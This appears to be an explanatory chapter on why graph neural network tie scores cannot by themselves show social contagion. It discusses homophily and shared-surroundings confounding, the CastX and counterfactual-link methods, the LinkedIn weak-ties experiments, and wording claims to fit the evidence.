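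Another arrow runs from Ana's past behaviour to her present behaviour. In the homophily path, each person's trait affects both their behaviour and the tie, $A_{ij}$. Two arrows meet at $A_{ij}$, which makes it a collider. Two people drawn at random have unrelated traits, so the path between them is closed. In the artificial society, such a pair has the same type half the time, while a tied pair has the same type nine times in ten. Selecting tied pairs therefore opens the path, and any model that predicts Ana's behaviour from her contacts' behaviour makes this selection.

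When the path is open, Ben's past behaviour is associated with Ana's present behaviour whether or not the contagion arrow exists. Shalizi and Thomas conclude that the effect of contagion is not identifiable without further assumptions, meaning that processes with different amounts of contagion can produce the same records. The path stays open even if we control for both people's other recorded behaviour, let ties change over time, add a third person, or assume that all relations are linear.

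If Ana names Ben as a friend but he doesn't name her, his behaviour may predict hers better than hers predicts his, even if neither influences the other. Some researchers had hoped to treat this difference as evidence of influence, because influence should run mainly from the person named to the person naming them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the coefficient was still larger in the expected direction of influence. This happened because people tended to name friends with middling values of the trait, and the trait's relation to behaviour was not linear. An explainer that scores the two arrows of a tie separately can have the same problem, so a higher score for the arrow from Ben to Ana doesn't show that he influences her.

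A person's own characteristics can be misread in the same way. In another simulation, people had a fixed trait, formed ties mostly with others who shared it, and started with random choices. They then repeatedly copied randomly chosen contacts. The trait had no effect on choices, but it came to predict them because copying made each cluster more uniform. In one run, the association was first significantly negative and later significantly positive. A model trained on such data could faithfully attribute a prediction to Ana's education even though her education only indicates whom she has been copying.

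### When the two can be told apart

Shalizi and Thomas give two conditions, either of which is enough. The recorded characteristics must account either for everything in the hidden traits that affects behaviour or for everything in them that affects who forms ties with whom. Both conditions would hold if the data for the artificial society included each person's type. Type A people would vote with probability 0.8 whatever their contacts did, and the tie's score would drop to 0.

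Real data rarely come close to including every trait that both leads people to become friends and affects the outcome being studied. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured. The injuries also change their weight, so weight seems to spread between friends. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to think of injuries and every other such trait, and have data on all of them.

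Partial control for type leaves a bias. Suppose a researcher in the artificial society guesses each person's type with 95% accuracy and makes mistakes at random. Among people with the same guessed type, the probability of voting would still be 0.067 higher for those whose contact voted than for those whose contact did not. That is less than a quarter of the original gap, but it would be highly statistically significant in a large dataset.

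The network itself may give better guesses of people's hidden traits. If similar people form ties, clusters in the network should consist of similar people, and controlling for the cluster should remove some of the confounding. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) thought that this would generally not remove all of it. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proves that the approach can work for two kinds of network, in which the probability of a tie depends either on the hidden communities two people belong to or on their positions in a hidden space. As such a network grows, its ties give increasingly accurate estimates of the hidden traits. Controlling for these estimates then gives an unbiased estimate of influence, provided that the effects are additive. The paper also gives bounds on the bias in a network of limited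 size.

Node embeddings also estimate positions from ties, so this result gives some support to Lüken and colleagues' proposal to use embeddings like propensity scores. But the proof covers networks that grow in one of these two ways, whereas a government register records ties by rules about addresses and employers.

Another approach is to compare with a contact who is similar to the person but can't have influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas cite Elwert and Christakis, who used ex-wives this way to study the widowhood effect, the rise in mortality after a spouse's death. Any association with an ex-wife's death reflects similarity, and only the excess for a current wife's death suggests influence. For tie scores, future contacts could serve the same purpose. If people who will become Ana's colleagues next year predict her vote as well as her present colleagues do, the present colleagues' scores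 aren't evidence of influence. In the artificial society, both groups would predict equally well.

### Shared surroundings

Ian and Joey may also both jump off the bridge because it is collapsing. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* treats shared surroundings as a second source of confounding, separate from homophily. Two people with a tie often live or work in the same conditions, which can affect them both.

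In a third society, people have no types and don't influence each other, but all ties are between neighbours. Half the streets have a polling station nearby, and 76.8% of their residents vote, compared with 23.2% elsewhere. If Ben voted, Ana votes with probability 0.768² + 0.232² = 0.644, the same as in the other two societies.

| Society | Ana votes if Ben voted | Ana votes if Ben did not | Score of Ben's tie if he voted | Effect of persuading Ben |
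|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, no influence | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Copying | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.288 |
| Shared streets, no influence | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0 |

This problem is especially serious for register networks, because shared surroundings define their ties. For example, if an employer closes, two colleagues may both lose income in the same month. A model that predicts one colleague's income from the other's will give their tie a high score even though neither affected the other.

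Assigning ties at random removes homophily but not shared surroundings. If a university assigns roommates by lottery, their traits are unrelated at first, but both may sleep badly because of the same noisy street. An experimenter can rule out both explanations by randomly changing something for one roommate alone, such as by sending a reminder to vote, and then observing the other.

### Methods that call themselves causal or counterfactual

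Some methods for GNNs use terms from causal research, such as "treatment", "control group" and "counterfactual". Whether their results apply to society depends on what the method changes and whose response it measures.

#### CastX: an experiment on the model

CastX is an explainer for GNNs that classify whole networks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *CastX* that most causal explainers remove a tie from only one network, so the result may be a fluke. Their method randomly adds and removes ties to make a group of slightly altered copies of the network, then deletes the tie in question from every copy and averages the change in the model's output. They call this average a conditional average treatment effect, a term from research on medical and social interventions. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, uses the average to remove unimportant ties one by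 one.

A permutation test then checks each tie. For each of $n$ copies, let $I_i$ measure how well the network supports the model's original prediction, and let $I_i^{\setminus e}$ be the same measure without tie $e$. The test statistic is

$$T=\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I_i^{\setminus e}\right|.$$

The program pools all $2n$ values, splits them at random into two equal groups many times, and computes the difference between the group means each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference of at least $T$. If it is below 0.1, CastX keeps the tie. For one molecule, CastX kept a bond between oxygen and nitrogen with a p-value of 0.076 and dropped four other bonds with p-values between 0.12 and 0.78.

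A small p-value is easy to misread here because the researcher chooses the number of copies. Suppose deleting a tie lowers the measure by exactly 0.02 in every copy, and the copies vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten copies, the p-value would typically be about 0.65. With 1,000 copies, it would be below 0.001, although neither the tie nor the model has changed. The test also ignores that each copy gives a pair of values, one with the tie and one without. A test on the paired differences would detect the constant effect with far fewer copies. The size of the average change is therefore more informative than the p-value.

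CastX did well as an explainer. When Yu and colleagues kept only a fifth of each of its explanations, the model still predicted the same class for 99% of molecules and 49% of Reddit discussion networks, compared with 65% and 10% for GNNExplainer.

The word "causal" is justified for the model, because deleting an input and rerunning a program is an experiment on the program. But every number in the test comes from the trained model, and no person's behaviour changes. If someone adapted CastX to predictions about one person and applied it to the society with two types, it could correctly find a significant effect of Ben's tie on the prediction. A CastX result supports a statement such as "deleting this tie changes this model's output on networks like this one".

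#### Counterfactual links: matched pairs of people

In *Learning from Counterfactual Links for Link Prediction*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) ask whether Alice and Adam, two close friends who live in the same neighbourhood, would still be friends if they didn't live near each other. A model may rely so heavily on neighbourhood that it misses other reasons for friendship, such as family relationships or common interests.

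Nobody can observe the same two people both with and without a shared neighbourhood, so the method looks for a substitute. The treatment $T_{ij}$ is 1 if persons $i$ and $j$ belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. With $\tilde x$ for a person's embedding and $d$ for distance, the method finds the most similar pair with the opposite treatment:

$$(a,b)=\arg\min_{a,b}\ \big[d(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_a)+d(\tilde x_j,\tilde x_b)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad T_{ab}=1-T_{ij}.$$

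If the closest such pair to Alice and Adam is Helen and Bob, who are friends but live in different neighbourhoods, the method infers that Alice and Adam would probably be friends even if they lived in different neighbourhoods. This substitute outcome is called a counterfactual link. If no pair is similar enough, the method uses the observed outcome. A GNN is then trained on both the observed and the counterfactual links.

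We can read the result as the effect of a shared neighbourhood only if we assume that matched pairs differ in nothing else that affects friendship. If Alice and Adam are cousins and the data don't contain family ties, Helen and Bob are a poor substitute for them. Shalizi and Thomas found the same requirement very hard to meet.

In the example, the treatment is where a person lives, but the method's main version uses Louvain communities instead. These are chosen to have many ties inside them, so the treatment partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain. It is also unclear what it would mean to move Alice to another community while leaving her ties as they are.

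Zhao and colleagues designed the method to improve link prediction, and it achieved state-of-the-art results on benchmark data. Those results don't validate the counterfactual answers, because the benchmarks contain only observed ties. Matching lets us compare pairs within a community to pairs across communities that have similar embeddings, but calling the difference an effect requires a separate argument that the matched pairs are comparable.

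### Evidence that does bear on causes

Unlike a comparison of people at a single moment, a panel study surveys the same people repeatedly as they gain and lose ties. It can compare each person with their earlier self, so stable differences between people do not affect the result. In the society with two types, a panel study would show that gaining a contact who votes changes nobody's probability of voting.

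Panels can still mislead if people of different types also change at different rates. Suppose voting rises by ten percentage points among type A between two surveys, for reasons unrelated to contacts, and stays level among type B. Nine in ten people who gain a type A contact are type A themselves, so voting among them rises by nine points. Only one in ten people who gain a type B contact are type A, so voting among them rises by one point. The eight-point difference would look like influence from the new contacts. The hidden trait in Shalizi and Thomas's simulation of directed ties worked the same way, because people with more of it changed faster.

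#### The LinkedIn experiments

Random assignment controls for hidden traits, even ones nobody has thought of. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) used it in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* to test an influential sociological theory that people find jobs more through acquaintances than through close friends, because acquaintances have information that people's own circles lack. Earlier studies of large datasets had suggested the opposite.

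LinkedIn recommends new contacts to its members through a feature called "People You May Know". The company had randomly assigned members to different versions of the algorithm, some of which led to more weak ties than others. The study analysed two sets of these experiments. The 2015 set involved over 4 million members and 19 million new ties. The 2019 set involved over 16 million members, about 2 billion new ties, 70 million job applications and 600,000 new jobs.

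Rajkumar and colleagues measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages between the two people. The other was the overlap between their contacts before the tie formed:

$$\frac{M_{ij}}{D_i+D_j-M_{ij}-2},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the number of contacts they share and $D_i$ and $D_j$ are their total numbers of contacts. If Ana has 60 contacts, Ben has 40 and they share ten, the strength is 10/88, or about 0.11.

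Members were free to ignore the recommendations, so comparing those who accepted with those who didn't would have brought the selection problem back. The study instead used the random assignment as an instrument, counting only the differences in ties that the assignment caused. Suppose members assigned to one version average 0.2 more weak ties and 0.01 more job applications than members assigned to another. If the version affects applications only through these ties, each extra weak tie adds 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 applications. With several versions that change weak and strong ties in different proportions, a regression can separate the two effects.

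An ordinary regression on the 2015 data again favoured strong ties, but the experimental analysis contradicted it. When the study measured strength by messages, the weakest ties increased job moves the most and the strongest ties the least. When it used shared contacts instead, the probability of a job move rose up to about ten shared contacts and then fell. In the 2019 data, adding weak ties also led to more job applications.

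A model trained to predict job moves from ordinary LinkedIn data would probably rely on the same correlations as the ordinary regression and give strong ties the higher scores. These scores could be entirely faithful to the model, but a company that used them to choose which ties to recommend would favour the ties that help least.

The experiments' results apply best to members who saw and used the recommendations. These members were slightly younger and more active in looking for work. The study counted a job move as coming through a tie when someone joined a company where an existing contact already worked, which doesn't prove that the contact helped. The effects are also averages over millions of ties, so even these experiments can't show that Ana got her job because of Ben.

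#### Which part of a study is experimental

A study can contain an experiment without randomising the ties. Baldassarri and de Jong (2025), in *Partisanship Meets Social Networks*, surveyed Americans during the 2022 congressional elections about the party loyalties of their close contacts and acquaintances. People with politically mixed networks were less hostile towards supporters of the other party. In a separate experiment, prompting respondents to think about similarities between their acquaintances in the two parties reduced hostility.

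The experiment shows an effect of the prompt. That effect is consistent with the idea that knowing people from the other party reduces hostility, but the survey results could also arise because less hostile people make such acquaintances more easily. The abstract words the two findings differently, using "associated with" for the networks and "reduces" for the experiment. The subtitle describes mixed relationships as buffering animosity, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on ties supports.

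### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Experiments on ties are expensive and often impossible, but scores can help researchers decide what to test. If a model of voting gives high scores to ties between colleagues and low scores to ties between neighbours, workplaces may be a better place to look for influence than neighbourhoods. If the explanation turns out to be homophily, the finding can still be useful, because researchers can then ask how people with similar politics end up with the same employers.

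In *Beyond Parents?*, Garcia-Bernardo, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) develop this use of prediction with Dutch register data, although they compare whole models instead of scoring ties. They call the difference in performance between a simple model and a more flexible one a prediction gap. A large gap means that the data contain a pattern that the simple, theory-based model misses, but they note that the gap does not explain the pattern.

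Researchers followed 188,011 children who finished primary school in 2010 and predicted which of them would have a university degree by 2023. Logistic regression and gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, used summaries such as the average income in the neighbourhood. A two-layer GNN used the network of relatives, classmates and neighbours directly. The main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

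Overall, the GNN reached a correlation of 0.348, only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, and made only 247 more correct predictions among the 37,603 children in the test set. Adding information about the parents to basic characteristics such as gender had raised the correlation from about 0.19 to 0.32. Also adding information about households, grandparents, schools and neighbourhoods raised it only to about 0.35.

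Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues stress that this doesn't make schools and neighbourhoods causally unimportant. Parents with more money and education choose better-off surroundings for their children, so a model given data on the parents already has much of the information about the surroundings. As an extreme case, suppose all children of graduates attend one school and all other children another, and the first school raises a child's chance of a degree from 20% to 80%. If the model's inputs include the parents' education, ties between classmates add no information and could all get a score of 0. Moving a child to the first school would still raise the chance by 60 percentage points, so a low tie score is as weak a guide to causes as a high one.

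The models did differ substantially for children whose father had died or was missing from the records, with correlations of 0.17 for logistic regression, 0.21 for boosting and 0.25 for the GNN. The improvement was concentrated among girls, and children without a registered mother showed no comparable gap. Support from relatives outside the household or differences in how schools respond might explain the pattern, but the researchers leave the question open.

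This gives later studies a specific group and question to examine, which is the most an exploratory comparison can offer. The result also needs checking before anyone looks for a mechanism, because the researchers compared many subgroups and some gaps will be large by chance. About 5% of the children had no known father, which would mean roughly 1,900 in the test set, about half of them girls. Repeating the comparison with the next year's cohort would be a simple test.

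A high score for colleagues suggests a hypothesis about workplaces, which then has to predict something that homophily and shared surroundings would not. For example, if colleagues influence each other's votes, present colleagues should predict a person's vote better than future ones, and reminding one colleague to vote should raise turnout among the others. These tests should use data from new people, because the old data would partly confirm the pattern that suggested the hypothesis.

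### Wording that fits the evidence

Researchers often overstate what a tie's score shows by using a causal verb such as "drives", "shapes" or "influences". The phrase "matters for voting" is ambiguous because it could refer to the model or to voters. The table uses invented results to show how to word claims based on different kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
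|---|---|
| A tie score | "The explainer ranked Ben's tie first for this prediction." |
| A score and a deletion test | "Without Ben's tie, the model's probability that Ana votes falls from 0.64 to 0.50." |
| Similar results from many refitted models | "Models trained on these data tend to use ties between colleagues to predict voting." |
| Better predictions for new people when the model has the ties | "Colleagues' past votes help to predict whether a person votes." |
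| A comparison that controls for recorded traits | "Among people of the same age and education, those whose colleagues vote are more likely to vote." |
| The same comparison, with reasons to rule out hidden traits and shared surroundings | "If these assumptions hold, voting by colleagues raises a person's probability of voting by three points." |
| An experiment that randomly changed the ties | "Adding weak ties increased job applications among the members studied." |
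| An experiment that randomly changed the contacts' behaviour | "Reminding one colleague to vote raised turnout among the others." |

The evidence in one row doesn't always include the evidence in the rows above it. An experiment can show that reminders spread between colleagues even if no model uses the ties between them. A model can also use those ties even if reminders don't spread through them, so a report that makes both claims needs evidence for each.
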